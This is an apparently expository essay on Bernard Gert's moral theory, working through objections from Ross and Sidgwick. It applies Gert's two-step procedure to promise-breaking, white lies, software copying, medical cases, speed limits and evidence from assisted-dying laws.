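In Gert's sense, the student who cheats is arrogant because she takes a permission for herself that she would refuse to give openly to other people. She may still be shy and ashamed, since Gert's charge does not concern a person's attitude, whereas in everyday speech it would.

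A violation can be unjustified without being arrogant in this sense. A reckless student might be happy for everyone to know that they are allowed to cheat. She makes no special exception for herself, but her cheating is still unjustified because no informed, impartial, rational person would agree with her.

The charge of arrogance can also apply to just one of two people who do the same thing. Suppose a dying man asks his doctor about his son, who was killed that morning, and informed people disagree about whether the doctor may lie. A doctor who would publicly allow such lies can tell one without arrogance. A colleague who thinks doctors should never be allowed to tell them, but tells one anyway because the patient is an old friend, acts arrogantly, even though both lies are weakly justified.

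### Whether weighing the reasons would be enough

W. D. Ross thought that facts such as having made a promise or being able to help someone give people moral reasons, and that people decide what to do by weighing these reasons in each case. A follower of Ross could object that Gert's second step is unnecessary, because people have already collected all the morally relevant facts by the end of the first step and could reach a verdict by weighing them.

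In his review of *Common Morality*, Philip Stratton-Lake was surprised that the book never mentioned Ross, whose theory philosophers generally regard as the closest to common-sense morality. Stratton-Lake drew a contrast that supports the objection that the second step is idle, though he did not raise that objection himself. Ross's principles state reasons, whereas Gert's rules are commands, and a person who accepts a command can still ask why she should obey it. If Ross's reasons explain why people should keep a promise, they plausibly also explain when people may break it.

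Gert nearly conceded the point. In 2011 he wrote that someone who is clear about the morally relevant features of a violation will usually have the correct intuition about whether it is acceptable. But in a passage of the 1998 book that Hallgarth quotes, he had insisted that people need both steps whenever they are considering a violation. The two remarks are consistent if the intuition is a fast, practised form of the comparison, like a fluent speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical.

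Since the 2004 book does not discuss Ross, a reply to his followers has to draw on other parts of Gert's theory. The best available reply is that Ross left the weight of each reason to judgment, so a biased person can weigh the reasons in her own favour. The student who cheats will probably give a lot of weight to her future patients. But in Gert's second step she has to predict what rival applicants, examiners and patients would do, and other people can challenge those predictions with evidence.

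A surgeon deciding whether to lie to a frightened patient also has to consider effects that her own lie would not cause. One secret lie would calm him without making other patients lose faith in their doctors, but they could lose faith if everyone knew that such lies were allowed.

Gert could add that anyone who weighs his list of features already relies on the second step, because his test of relevance depends on what impartial rational people would publicly allow. In the triage case, the effects of public knowledge explain why the emergency matters. A follower of Ross can also count the emergency as a reason, but must explain separately why it is one.

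A follower of Ross could answer that Gert gives the wrong explanation, because the surgeon wrongs this patient by lying to him, whatever other patients would do if they knew. This answer is persuasive when a violation directly injures somebody. For example, how frightened other prisoners would be seems irrelevant to whether we should condemn the doctors who killed one. The answer is less persuasive for a rule such as "Obey the law", because a hungry driver at an empty crossing who weighs only the facts of her own case will find very little reason to obey the law instead of getting to her dinner sooner.

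### Secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English utilitarian, thought that an act could be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) recount in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, a Polish version of an earlier paper, that he distinguished "enlightened utilitarians", who could live by refined and complicated rules with exceptions, from the rest of the community. He also suggested that utilitarians should keep this opinion about secrecy fairly secret. Bernard Williams called the view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its followers to colonial officials who govern people by principles they do not disclose to them.

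In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick and named Gert among the philosophers whose idea of morality conflicts with his. A morality like Sidgwick's is called esoteric. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines a theory as esoteric if, were it true, some people would have sufficient reason by its own standards not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

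Many secret acts are compatible with Gert's procedure. For example, an undercover officer hides her lies from the gang, but everyone can know that the police may lie to gangs. Gert required people to be willing to make the permission public, but they may keep a particular use of it secret. An objection based on secrecy needs a case in which the results would be worse if everyone knew the violation was allowed than if everyone knew it was not, but a single secret violation would have better results than following the rule.

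Suppose two climbers are trapped on a mountain and one is dying. He has left his savings to his companion, and he asks her to promise to spend them on a marble tomb. She promises, he dies content, and she gives the money to a children's hospital. Nobody else knows about the promise. If everyone knew that people may break a promise to the dying when there were no witnesses and the money could do much more good elsewhere, dying people could no longer take comfort in such promises, even from a companion who meant to keep her word.

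If the extra money for hospitals made up for this, world A would be better, and the companion could defend her act openly. If it did not, Sidgwick could still tell her to give the money to the hospital and keep quiet. Gert would consider breaking the promise unjustified, and arrogant if she would not publicly allow that kind of violation.

Brad Hooker, whose own moral theory de Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked for requiring publicity, replied to them in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He explained how far the secrecy can go if people judge every act, including praise, blame and advice, by its consequences. The companion might be right to break her promise, and others might be right to punish her if they found out. It could even be wrong to recommend such an act in private. Hooker noted that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons for openness and for avoiding esoteric morality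 in most circumstances, so they and Gert disagree mainly about rare cases.

Gert's actual answer is that people are fallible. In 2011 he complained that Kant and many utilitarians treat morality as a guide for all-knowing and all-powerful beings. He was not replying specifically to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, but the point applies to the companion. She may overestimate what the hospital will do with the money, or overlook a letter in which the dead man told his sister about the tomb. People who think they have found a harmless secret exception are often wrong, and nobody can correct them because they cannot discuss it.

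This is a strong reason to distrust secret exceptions, but a defender of Sidgwick can accept it. If the companion is right about everything in this case, her general fallibility doesn't make the results any worse. Gert's view of morality as a public system allows a further reply. The dying man took comfort in her promise only because he did not know the conditions under which she was prepared to break it. People subject to a moral system should be able to know what it permits others to do to them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could fairly say that this assumes the publicity requirement they reject.

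Gert might then appeal to what people ordinarily think, since he claimed to describe a morality they already share. Most people would probably condemn the companion if they learned what she had done. But their condemnation would not settle the dispute, because Sidgwick thought there were good utilitarian reasons for most people to keep believing that secrecy cannot make a wrong act right.

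## Three cases worked through with numbers

Gert put no figures on harms and benefits, so the numbers below are invented. Using them requires people to state their assumptions and shows how far an assumption could be wrong before the verdict changed, but it doesn't make an estimate more accurate. The verdict changes at the break-even value, where allowing a kind of violation and not allowing it are equally good. A unit of harm represents how bad one person thinks something is, so someone who ranked the harms differently would use different numbers.

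Maya has promised to return a borrowed ladder by noon. On the way she finds a cyclist bleeding heavily in an empty lane. She presses on the wound until an ambulance comes, and returns the ladder that evening. Leila gives a dull speech at her sister's wedding and asks Tom how it went. He says it was lovely. Ana, as before, illegally copies a £60 drawing program for Ben. The first step produces the following descriptions.

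| Question | Maya's late ladder | Tom's compliment | Ana's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule broken | Keep your promises | Do not deceive | Obey the law, and perhaps keep your promises |
| 2. Harms | Causes slight inconvenience, prevents a likely death | Avoids hurt feelings | May cost the maker a sale, prevents no serious harm |
| 3. Beliefs and desires of the person harmed | The friend wants the ladder by noon, but would want the cyclist helped | Leila hopes for praise and believes Tom is sincere | The maker wants to be paid |
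| 4. Special duties | None | None | None |
| 5. Goods gained | None | A little pleasure | Ben enjoys the program |
| 6. Violation prevented | No | No | No |
| 7. Violation punished | No | No | No |
| 8. Better alternative | None, since nobody else is there to help | Perhaps some honest praise | Ben could use a free program |
| 9. Intentional or only knowing | Knowing, since being late does nothing for the cyclist | Intentional | Intentional |
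| 10. Emergency | Yes | No | No |

### Breaking a trivial promise to help an injured person

Gert wrote that everyone considers it morally acceptable to break a trivial promise in order to help an injured person. The second step should therefore clearly favour Maya.

Suppose the broken promise causes 1 unit of harm and the untreated injury 1,000. If everyone knows that people may break trivial promises in such emergencies, some will take advantage, like a man who overslept and says he stopped to help a cyclist. Suppose there are k extra false claims for every real emergency, each also causing 1 unit of harm because it leaves somebody waiting for no good reason.

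For each real emergency, the harm in world A (violation allowed) is 1 for the real broken promise plus k for the false claims. In world N (not allowed), people keep their promises and the injury goes untreated, so the harm is 1,000. The gain from allowing the violation is therefore

1,000 − (1 + k) = 999 − k.

The break-even value is k = 999, so allowing the violation is better if it leads to fewer than 999 extra false claims for every real emergency. People would surely stop believing the excuse long before there were that many. Even someone who rated the injury at only 100 units and expected 20 false claims would find a gain of 79. It is hard to imagine an informed and impartial person whose numbers would reverse the verdict, so the violation is strongly justified.

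This result depends heavily on the promise being trivial. The next table keeps the injury at 1,000 units but increases the harm of breaking the promise, assuming promises broken on false claims are equally important.

| Cost of each broken promise | Gain from allowing the violation | Break-even value of k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 − k | 999 |
| 100 | 900 − 100k | 9 |
| 500 | 500 − 500k | 1 |

If Maya had promised to drive a friend to an important hospital appointment, breaking the promise might cause 500 units of harm. Her own reason for stopping would still be good, since the injury is twice as bad as the missed appointment. But one extra false claim of an emergency for every real one would cancel the gain.

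The calculation also assumes that nobody in world N would stop for the cyclist. Many people would help even if they thought morality forbade it. If nine in ten would, allowing the violation makes a difference in only one case in ten, and the gain falls to 99.9 − k. The break-even value is then about 100 false claims. This leaves out the blame that the nine who stop would face in world N for doing something most people admire.

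A change in the first step can matter more than any of these adjustments. Suppose that when Maya arrives, a nurse is already treating the cyclist and needs no help. Stopping then prevents no harm, so the gain is −1 − k, which is negative even if nobody ever makes a false claim. If Maya described her act only as "breaking a promise at the scene of an accident", she would miss this difference.

The calculation leaves out any loss of trust in promises. This simplification is reasonable because people who lend ladders already know accidents happen. In the case of Tom's compliment, though, the main harm is loss of trust.

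### Lying to spare someone's feelings

Gert used lies of this kind to show that people can agree on every feature of a violation and still disagree about whether to allow it. They disagree about whether, if everyone knew such lies were allowed, the loss of trust would do more harm than the hurt feelings the lies prevent.

Suppose that in world A each person hears 10 more of these lies a year than in world N, and each lie spares 0.6 units of hurt. This is a benefit of 6 units. Each person also hears 40 sincere reassurances a year. These are worth less in world A, because the listener knows that the speaker is allowed to lie. If each one loses d units of value, the yearly gain from allowing the lies is

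6 − 40d.

| Value lost per sincere reassurance (d) | Total loss of trust | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | +2 |
| 0.15 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | −2 |

Each lie spares 0.6 units and there are four sincere reassurances for every lie, so the break-even value of d is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. Somebody who thinks each sincere reassurance would lose 0.1 units should publicly allow the lies, and somebody who thinks it would lose 0.2 should not. Nobody has measured d, and a person's guess will partly depend on how trusting she thinks people are.

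Tom can see Leila smile, but he can't see the many small occasions when other people doubt a sincere compliment. Anyone who estimates d from memory is therefore likely to set it too low.

The formula also treats the lies as fully effective, but listeners who discount sincere reassurances will discount the lies too, like the surgeon's patients. Suppose a fully believed reassurance is worth 1 unit, so that d is also the fraction of its value that suspicion removes, and suppose the lies lose the same fraction of their benefit. The 10 lies then spare 6 × (1 − d) units, and the net gain is

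6 × (1 − d) − 40d = 6 − 46d.

The break-even value falls to about 0.13. Someone who estimates d at 0.1 would still allow the lies, but the gain drops from 2 units to 1.4.

What people would say in world N makes a bigger difference. The figure of 0.6 applies if Tom's only alternative to lying is to tell Leila that her speech was dull. But he could truthfully tell her that the guests loved the story about her sister's first car. If such tactful honesty would spare 0.4 of the 0.6 units, lying spares only 0.2 more each time. The yearly gain is then 2 − 40d, so the break-even value of d is 0.05. A person who still estimates d at 0.1 now finds a loss of 2 units instead of a gain of 2.

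People who disagree about white lies should therefore check whether they have the same alternative in mind. One may be comparing the lie with a blunt insult and the other with a tactful reply.

Some lies that seem similar also belong to a different kind of violation. If Leila were going to give the same speech again the following week, Tom's compliment would deprive her of the chance to improve it. That harm would change the answer to the second question in the first step, so the numbers above would no longer apply.

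### Copying software for a friend

Gert (1999), in *Common morality and computing*, accepted that common morality cannot resolve every ethical issue in computing, but thought it clearly shows that illegally copying software for a friend is immoral. He cited Helen Nissenbaum's essay "Should I Copy My Neighbor's Software?" Invented figures would not help much with this case, because people disagree about which effects count and which worlds to compare.

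Gert (2006) discussed a similar case on the website AskPhilosophers. Someone who wanted to abolish copyright had asked whether it was wrong to share copyrighted songs and videos online. Gert replied that if sharing them is illegal, it is wrong. He held that, except in special circumstances, it is immoral to break a law that some impartial rational persons regard as justified, and he thought it rational to regard this law as justified.

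The word "some" is surprising because one might expect informed people who are divided about the law to be divided about breaking it too, which would make Ana's copying weakly justified. The second step suggests why a person who wants to abolish copyright can still be unwilling to publicly allow people to ignore it. Almost every law has some informed and impartial opponents. If everyone knew that people may break any law they reasonably oppose, tax laws and speed limits would restrain only those who already agreed with them.

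Weckert argued in *Intellectual property rights and computer software* that copying software is much less obviously wrong than people commonly assume, except insofar as it is wrong to act illegally. Gert could agree with nearly all of this, because he needs only the exception. Ana breaks the law, so she must justify her act even if it would not be wrong in a country without software copyright. Her only justification is that Ben would enjoy the program.

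*Microsoft on Copyright* objects to this use of the law. It distinguishes inalienable rights, which it is wrong in itself to violate, from merely legal rights, which a society grants because they have good consequences. Copyright is a merely legal right, so whether infringing it is wrong depends on the good or harm likely to result. The paper adds that in some important cases an infringement benefits both the supplier and the users. For instance, Ben might learn to use the drawing program at home and then persuade his employer to buy twenty copies.

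Gert could accept that copyright exists for its consequences, but he would estimate the consequences of publicly allowing such copying. Ben's employer might then see no reason to pay for twenty copies either. When copying helps the maker, the maker can permit it, as many firms do by giving students free licences, which makes the copying legal. The objection is strongest when the maker has gone out of business and nobody is left to give permission or lose a sale. But that is a different kind of violation from Ana's, so an impartial person could allow it without allowing hers.

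Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement, wanted to remove intellectual property protection from software. According to *Is unauthorized copying of software theft?*, he thought that people who sign a typical software licence betray their neighbours. He predicted that removing the protection would not threaten innovation, because dedicated programmers enjoy their work enough to keep doing it. If there were fewer of them, he thought, better and more widely available programs would make up for the loss.

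If Stallman's predictions are right, they support abolishing copyright in software. They give Ana less support, because he compared a world with copyright to one without it. Gert's second step compares two worlds that both have copyright, and in one of them everyone knows that people may ignore it for their friends. After abolition, software firms would know they could not rely on selling copies, and could charge for support or custom work instead. In Gert's world A, firms would still be selling copies, and the most scrupulous customers would pay for programs that everyone else got from a friend.

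Stallman's predictions still matter in the second step. If good programs would appear whether or not people paid for copies, the loss in world A is smaller than Gert's argument requires. An informed and impartial person who agreed with Stallman, and who cared a great deal about sharing, might publicly allow Ana's copying, which would make it weakly justified. Gert can avoid this result if the right description of her act is "breaking a disputed law for a small benefit", but someone who thinks the details of this law matter will want them in the description. Gert's verdict against Ana is plausible, but he was too confident in calling the answer clear.

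People also offer more personal excuses. Traiger (2007) answered a question from someone who wanted to download a program that cost far more than he would ever pay. The questioner argued that the developer lost nothing, and said he would buy the program if it ever became affordable. Traiger first asked where the copy on the internet had come from. If a customer had accepted a licence that forbade sharing and then uploaded the program, that customer broke a promise as well as the law. Ana may have made the same promise when she accepted the licence for her own copy.

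The offer to pay later does not help much in the second step. If everyone knew that people may take a program now and buy it once they consider it affordable, those who took it would be judging the price of something they already had, and few would decide that it had fallen far enough.

*Bernard Gert's 'Morality' and Its Application to Computer Ethics* considers several likely objections to Gert's argument and concludes that none succeeds. It then extends the argument to other common excuses for illegal copying.

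### Criticism from medical cases

Gert thought that describing the moral system explicitly rarely settles a question that had seemed controversial, but he gave a medical example in which it did. The disagreement was over whether a competent, terminally ill patient who rationally refuses food and fluids differs morally from one who refuses medical treatment. Under Gert's ten questions, the two refusals seem alike. A doctor who overrode either would deprive the patient of freedom, against his wishes, to postpone a death that is already close. The doctor's duties are also the same in both cases. Someone who thinks that doctors must respect a refusal of antibiotics would therefore have to find a relevant difference to justify forcing a feeding tube on the patient.

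In *Gert's Moral Theory and its Application to Bioethics Cases* (2006), Carson Strong proposed that an ethical theory should give helpful and plausible results when people apply it to real cases. He examined Gert's theory and Gert's own attempts to apply it, and found serious difficulties. He concluded that the theory was unacceptable for resolving bioethics cases, including relatively uncontroversial ones. This last objection is the most damaging, because uncontroversial cases are the ones Gert expected his procedure to settle.

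Gert published a response, Strong replied, and Gert answered again in *A Reply to Carson Strong* (2006). He wrote there that Strong's reply showed what happens when people do not acknowledge that they disagree about the facts of a case or the meaning of the words that describe them. He hoped the exchange would reduce this disagreement.

The mistake Gert described is easy to make. Suppose a hospital ethics committee is discussing an elderly man with a gangrenous foot who refused an amputation that would probably save his life. One member has read that he refused repeatedly and calmly, and understood that he would die. Another has read that he refused at night with a high fever and agreed to the operation the next morning. The first member considers what would happen if everyone knew that surgeons may operate on competent patients against their will. The second considers what would happen if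 everyone knew that surgeons may rely on consent given after a fever has passed. They reach opposite verdicts, but both could be right about the kind of violation they have in mind, so more careful estimates in the second step would not make them agree.

Their practical error is to start estimating before checking that they are judging the same violation, and the word "refuses" makes the error harder to notice. The committee could avoid this by having each member answer the ten questions separately in writing, using plain facts such as what the man said, when he said it and what his temperature was. Gert recommended something similar in 2011, when he wrote that describing a situation by its morally relevant features helps people discover whether they disagree about the facts.

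Gert's own exchange with Strong casts some doubt on this advice. Both men had studied the list of features closely, yet by Gert's account they still argued past each other in print. If Gert was right about why, Strong's criticism may not count against the second step, but it shows that the first step is harder to carry out than Gert suggested.

Another error is to leave out a professional's special duties. *Uncommon misconceptions and common morality*, a response to the critic Rhodes, quotes her argument that if common morality and medical ethics were the same, doctors and everyone else would be justified in behaving in the same ways. If a man tells his neighbour that he has epilepsy and doesn't ask her to keep it secret, she probably does nothing wrong by mentioning it to his brother. But a nurse who read it in his medical notes and told the brother would break a duty of confidentiality.

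Gert's theory can explain this difference without a separate morality for medicine. The nurse's job gives her a duty the neighbour does not have, so only she breaks the tenth rule, and the fourth question has a different answer for each of them. If a committee described both acts as "telling a relative about someone's illness" and compared the consequences of allowing that in general, it could easily excuse the nurse because the neighbour's remark seemed harmless.

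## When the procedure leaves the verdict open

Even if the committee discussing the man with the gangrenous foot settles what he said and when, and every member describes the same violation, the members may still disagree about whether to allow it. Gert thought that moral disagreement comes mainly from disagreement about the facts, which also occurs in science. But he listed four other sources that are specific to moral reasoning and can cause disagreement even when everyone agrees on the facts of the case.

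| People disagree about | Example | What evidence could show | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules protect | Boiling a live lobster | Whether lobsters feel pain | Whether the rules protect every animal that feels pain |
| How bad the harms are | A motorway speed limit | How many lives a lower limit saves | How much freedom is worth giving up to save a life |
| What would follow from public permission | Lying to spare someone's feelings | How people treat compliments where such lies are common | How they would treat them if everyone knew the lies were allowed |
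| What counts as breaking a rule | Switching off a ventilator | What doctors and patients do under each interpretation | Which of those results is better |

According to Gert, nobody doubts that the moral rules protect moral agents, meaning people who are responsible for what they do. Some people extend the same protection to every being that can feel. Others extend it to embryos, because an embryo will become a moral agent if nobody interferes with it. Still others extend it only to a fetus that can already feel. Research on when a fetus begins to feel pain could change the mind of someone who thinks feeling matters, but it is irrelevant to someone who thinks an embryo's future matters.

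Gert counted predictions among the disagreements that survive agreement on the facts because the predictions are usually counterfactual. Nobody will ever see a world in which everyone knows that kind lies are allowed, so people rely on their optimism or pessimism about human nature. In his chapter on business and the professions, Gert went further and called such beliefs "unverifiable".

That seems too strong. The calculation about white lies depended on how much trust a sincere compliment would lose, and a researcher could at least compare families or workplaces where people flatter each other often with those where they do so less. Hallgarth gave an example of experience settling a dispute that had looked ideological. Soon after the invention of the aeroplane, Brigadier General Billy Mitchell argued for military air power. Army, navy and congressional leaders rejected the idea, partly because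 it would divert money from the land and naval forces. The Second World War showed that he was right about the value of air power, but what aircraft can do is easier to test than how much people would trust one another.

### Speed limits

A government that sets a speed limit takes away some of its citizens' freedom, so it needs a justification. Gert used the choice between limits of 100 and 130 kilometres an hour to show how people can rank harms differently. The lower limit certainly takes a small freedom from millions of drivers, and it probably prevents some deaths and injuries.

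Suppose the lower speed limit saves 50 lives a year but takes five hours a year from each of ten million drivers. (These figures are invented, and the hours stand in for the lost freedom.) Drivers then give up 50 million hours, or a million for each life saved. That is about 114 years, longer than almost anyone lives, yet no driver loses more than five hours. Two people who accept these figures may still disagree about the limit. One may think that five hours is trivial compared with somebody's death. The other may think that people run small risks for convenience every day, and that the government should let them.

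Better evidence can still lead some people to agree. If a trial showed that the lower limit saved 100 lives instead of 50, people would be giving up half a million hours for each life saved. Someone willing to give up 700,000 hours for a life would now support the lower limit, although her ranking had not changed. Someone willing to give up only 100,000 would still oppose it.

Many political arguments mix a prediction with a ranking. Americans who argue about gun control disagree about whether it would reduce crime. Hallgarth pointed out that they would still disagree if they knew exactly what the results would be, because some would accept a slightly higher risk of harm to keep law-abiding people free to own guns. One way to find out which disagreement matters is to ask each side to suppose the other's prediction is correct. A person who would then change her verdict should look for better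 evidence, but more research on crime is unlikely to persuade someone whose verdict would stay the same.

### Why Gert wrote "estimated"

In the 1998 book, Gert wrote of "determining" the consequences of a violation being publicly allowed. In *Common Morality* he changed the word to "estimated". Hallgarth quotes his explanation that there is no clear procedure for determining what would follow if everyone knew that a kind of violation was allowed, or that it was not. Hallgarth did not think Gert had changed his view. Gert had already denied in the 1998 book that the procedure was a mechanical way of settling moral questions, and he had made the same point in "Justifying Violence" in 1969.

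The lack of a method for predicting consequences is only part of the difficulty, because even perfect predictions would not settle the two people's argument about the speed limit. Gert called a mechanically applied system "dangerous" because of cases like this. A computer program could easily find the best speed limit if somebody specified how many hours of travel time a life is worth. The result would look like a fact about roads, but much of it would depend on the number that person chose. When a case is open, a program would do better to report that.

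Gert also saw a practical danger in believing that every moral question has one answer. A person who believes this has to conclude that anyone who disagrees with her is uninformed, biased or irrational. In his experience on a hospital ethics committee, discussion went better when everyone accepted that a controversial problem could have more than one acceptable solution. The person responsible for the decision could then admit that her colleagues' proposals were acceptable and still act on the one she thought best.

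Gert thought that the existence of questions with more than one acceptable answer might be the strongest support moral theory could give to democracy, because if every question had one correct answer, the cleverest people ought to rule. But he did not think a vote could make a policy acceptable, since a majority can vote to deprive a minority of its freedom without justification. Voting is a fair way to choose between a limit of 100 and one of 130 because informed and impartial people could support either. Winning a vote does not justify a policy that no such person would publicly allow.

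### Whether most moral questions have one answer

Gert maintained that only a small minority of moral questions are open. People get the opposite impression, he thought, because they discuss abortion and euthanasia far more often than whether it is acceptable to hurt someone simply because you dislike him. Most moral matters are so uncontroversial that people don't make a conscious decision about them.

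Gert's claim that most moral questions have a single answer is plausible, but the size of that majority depends on what counts as a question. If not pushing a stranger off a train platform counts as answering one, then agreement is nearly total. That doesn't help a committee that meets only when somebody is unsure. The share with a single answer must be smaller among the questions people stop to ask, and Gert gave no count of those.

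Gert's best evidence was the hospital ethics committee he served on. In 1988 he claimed that all its disagreements turned out to be about the facts. By 1992, after more than ten years on the committee, he had softened this only slightly, and Hallgarth quotes him as writing that almost all of them did. This is stronger evidence than agreement about hurting strangers, because hospitals tend to refer their difficult cases to ethics committees. But the members worked in one American hospital, under the same laws and with much the same professional customs. They also had to give advice, which gave them a reason to stop arguing once they could see a compromise. Gert himself judged what each disagreement was about, even though his own theory was at stake.

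Arras asked why, if people overwhelmingly agree about the nature of morality, thinkers as able as Kant and Mill misdescribed it. Gert's comparison with grammar suggests an answer, since speakers of a language can agree on which sentences are correct while grammarians argue about the rules. This would defend the claim that people agree in their moral judgments, but not the claim that they reach those judgments by imagining public permission. Arras first took the second step to be mere stipulation, but on reflection he thought it looked like a philosopher's theory of right action, close to Kant's, and it would be odd if everyone reasoned with such a theory.

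Arras also questioned whether people's judgments agree as much as Gert claimed. Gert had written that no one discusses whether doctors may deceive patients into joining an experiment that cannot help them, because everyone knows that such deception is unjustified. Arras replied with the case of Chester Southam, a professor at a prestigious medical school. In 1963 Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly and debilitated patients to test a hypothesis in immunology. Southam had federal research money and the support of his profession, and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. According to Arras, people at the time were surprised that the New York State Board of Regents successfully charged him with unprofessional conduct.

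Gert could reply that Southam's supporters were not impartial, or had not considered what would happen if everyone knew that doctors were allowed to do this. Old people would have been afraid to enter a hospital, and few researchers would have wanted their own parents to be among the 22. This is a good argument against Southam, but it weakens the claim that everyone already agreed. Many intelligent people evidently did not, and if Gert can set aside anyone who disagrees as partial or uninformed, no survey could count against his claim. He could more safely claim that most people would reach the same verdict if they carried out both steps carefully, which could be tested.

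In *Comments on Gert*, Keulartz doubted that everyone agrees about the nature of morality, and doubted even more that everyone thinks its goal is to reduce harm. For example, nearly everyone condemns an employer who rejects qualified applicants because of their race, while people disagree about favouring applicants from groups that have suffered discrimination. Keulartz argued that Gert cannot explain this difference, because the amount of harm is the same in both cases.

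Rejecting one qualified applicant may do the same harm whichever group the applicant belongs to, but the second step compares policies. If everyone knew that employers may reject members of a group that already struggles to find work, those people could be shut out of whole professions. Other applicants would lose some jobs if everyone knew that employers may favour that group, but they could still find many others. Keulartz still has a point about fairness. Someone might oppose both policies because she thinks that only merit should count, even if favouring the excluded group did less harm overall. Her disagreement doesn't fit easily under any of Gert's four headings, unless a ranking of harms can include a view about who should bear them.

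### Assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands

In 2011, Gert made an exception to his remark that disputes about public permission depend on counterfactual predictions. The exception covers disputes over whether to start a public policy, since somebody may eventually try the policy and see what happens. One example is physician-assisted suicide, which he listed among the questions on which fully informed people can disagree.

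Many opponents of legalizing physician-assisted dying predict that families, doctors or insurers will pressure people who find it hard to resist. In 1994 a New York State task force warned that the risks would be greatest for people who were poor, elderly, members of a minority or without good medical care. Battin, van der Heide and colleagues (2007) collected such warnings in *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands* and looked for signs that they had come true.

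Oregon's law, which took effect in 1997, allows a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug to a terminally ill adult. Battin and colleagues used the state's reports on all 292 people who died this way from 1998 to 2006, about 0.15% of deaths in the state, and three independent studies. For the Netherlands, where doctors may also give the drug themselves, they used four national studies commissioned by the government, covering 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2005. Euthanasia at the patient's request and assisted suicide together accounted for about 1.8% of Dutch deaths in 2005. The researchers checked whether members of ten groups often described as vulnerable died with a doctor's help more often than others did.

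| Group | Oregon | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest patients | People of 85 or over made up 10% of assisted deaths and 21% of all deaths | 0.8% of deaths over the age of 80 were assisted, against 3.5% below 65 |
| Women | 46% of assisted deaths | 44% of assisted deaths |
| People without health insurance | 1% of assisted deaths | Practically everyone has insurance |
| People with little education | Terminally ill college graduates were 7.6 times as likely to die this way as those without a high school diploma | No direct figures |
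| Racial and ethnic minorities | 3% of assisted deaths, none of them African American | No figures |
| People with AIDS | 30 times as likely as people dying of chronic respiratory disease | 22% of deaths in an Amsterdam group of 131 men |

Only people with AIDS had a higher rate, and the Oregon figure for them comes from just six deaths. The evidence on depression is weaker. None of the 292 patients had a diagnosed mental illness that influenced the decision, but not every patient who asked for help saw a mental health specialist, and family doctors miss many cases of depression.

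The insurance figure needs adjusting for age. Battin and colleagues compared the 1% with the 16.9% of Oregon adults under 65 who had no insurance, but 198 of the 292 patients were 65 or older, when Medicare covers people. Three patients had no documented insurance, and the records did not show whether another four had any. If all seven were under 65, they would make up about 7% of the 94 patients of that age. The gap is smaller than the published comparison suggests, though the uninsured still appear less often than expected.

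The low rate among the oldest patients is also hard to interpret. About 80% of assisted deaths in both places involved cancer, and very old people more often die of other causes, including dementia, which can make them ineligible in Oregon. Battin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not always corrected for differences in diagnosis. They added that low rates among vulnerable people might mean either that the safeguards worked or that these people had less access to assistance.

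Finlay and George's *Legal physician-assisted suicide in Oregon and The Netherlands* (2011) questioned the study's methods and conclusions, concentrating on Oregon. It argued that race, gender and socioeconomic status don't capture who is vulnerable, because the wish for assisted suicide comes from other factors, including emotional ones. Finlay and George also disputed the findings on elderly people and on depression, according to *Research published in 2007 is called into question*, a summary by Living and Dying Well, a group sceptical of legalisation. Battin, van der Heide and colleagues replied that the critics had missed the point. They said the critics had objected to the study's limitations and not to its data, according to *Assisted dying debate in the Journal of Medical Ethics and beyond*, a summary by Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation.

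Finlay and George are right that comparing groups cannot reveal every kind of pressure. If a rich, well-educated widow were pressured by children who wanted their inheritance, her case would make the figures look more reassuring. But the New York task force had predicted greater risks for the poor, the elderly and minorities, and comparing groups is a fair way to test that prediction. The evidence up to 2006 counted strongly against it. A critic can still hold that individuals come under pressure, but that is a different prediction, and testing it would require interviews with patients and families or close study of individual cases.

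Later research suggests the same, at least for disabled people. *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws* reviews studies from the Netherlands and Belgium and a survey of twenty years of evidence from Oregon, and reports that none found a disproportionate effect on disabled people. It found comparatively little evidence from Canada, none of it specifically about disability.

### Why a law is only a proxy

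Battin and colleagues compared groups of patients within places where the practice was legal, whereas Gert's second step compares world A, where it is publicly allowed, with world N, where it is not. Estimating the difference between the two worlds also requires knowing what happens in world N, including how many patients suffer longer, kill themselves alone or get help from a doctor in secret.

Legal permission also differs from moral permission. An Oregon doctor may know the law allows her to write the prescription and still believe that doing so would be wrong, and her patient may believe the same about taking the drug. If everyone knew that both acts were morally allowed, some of these people would presumably change their minds, and there might be more assisted deaths. Relatives who are now ashamed to raise the subject might also do so more freely. Oregon's low numbers may therefore be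 due partly to moral disapproval that would be absent in world A.

The law also includes safeguards. In Oregon two doctors must confirm that the patient has six months or less to live, and the patient must ask twice aloud, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing. Morality has no officials to check that such safeguards are followed. Someone applying the procedure could include them in her description of the violation, which would make the Oregon figures more relevant to her estimate. The figures would be much less relevant if a doctor helped a friend to die with no second opinion and no waiting period.

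In practice, though, people learn partly from the law what others consider acceptable. *Public reasoning about voluntary assisted dying*, an analysis of submissions to the Parliament of Queensland in Australia, found people worried that a law would lead the community to see vulnerable lives as expendable. If they are right, legal permission gradually leads to moral permission, and a long-standing law is a better proxy for moral permission than a new one. The Dutch evidence may therefore be more useful, since doctors in the Netherlands had practised euthanasia openly since the 1980s, under guidelines from the courts and the medical association, before the statute of 2002.

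Better evidence about abuse would address only part of the dispute over assisted dying. In *Physician-Assisted Dying and the Slippery Slope*, Battin (2008) separated two objections, that killing is wrong and that people will abuse the permission. Someone can hold either without the other. In Gert's terms, the fear of abuse is a prediction about the effects of public permission, which can be checked against the figures from Oregon and the Netherlands. Those figures are not evidence for or against the belief that a doctor who ends a life breaks the rule against killing and that relief from suffering is not a good enough reason to break it.

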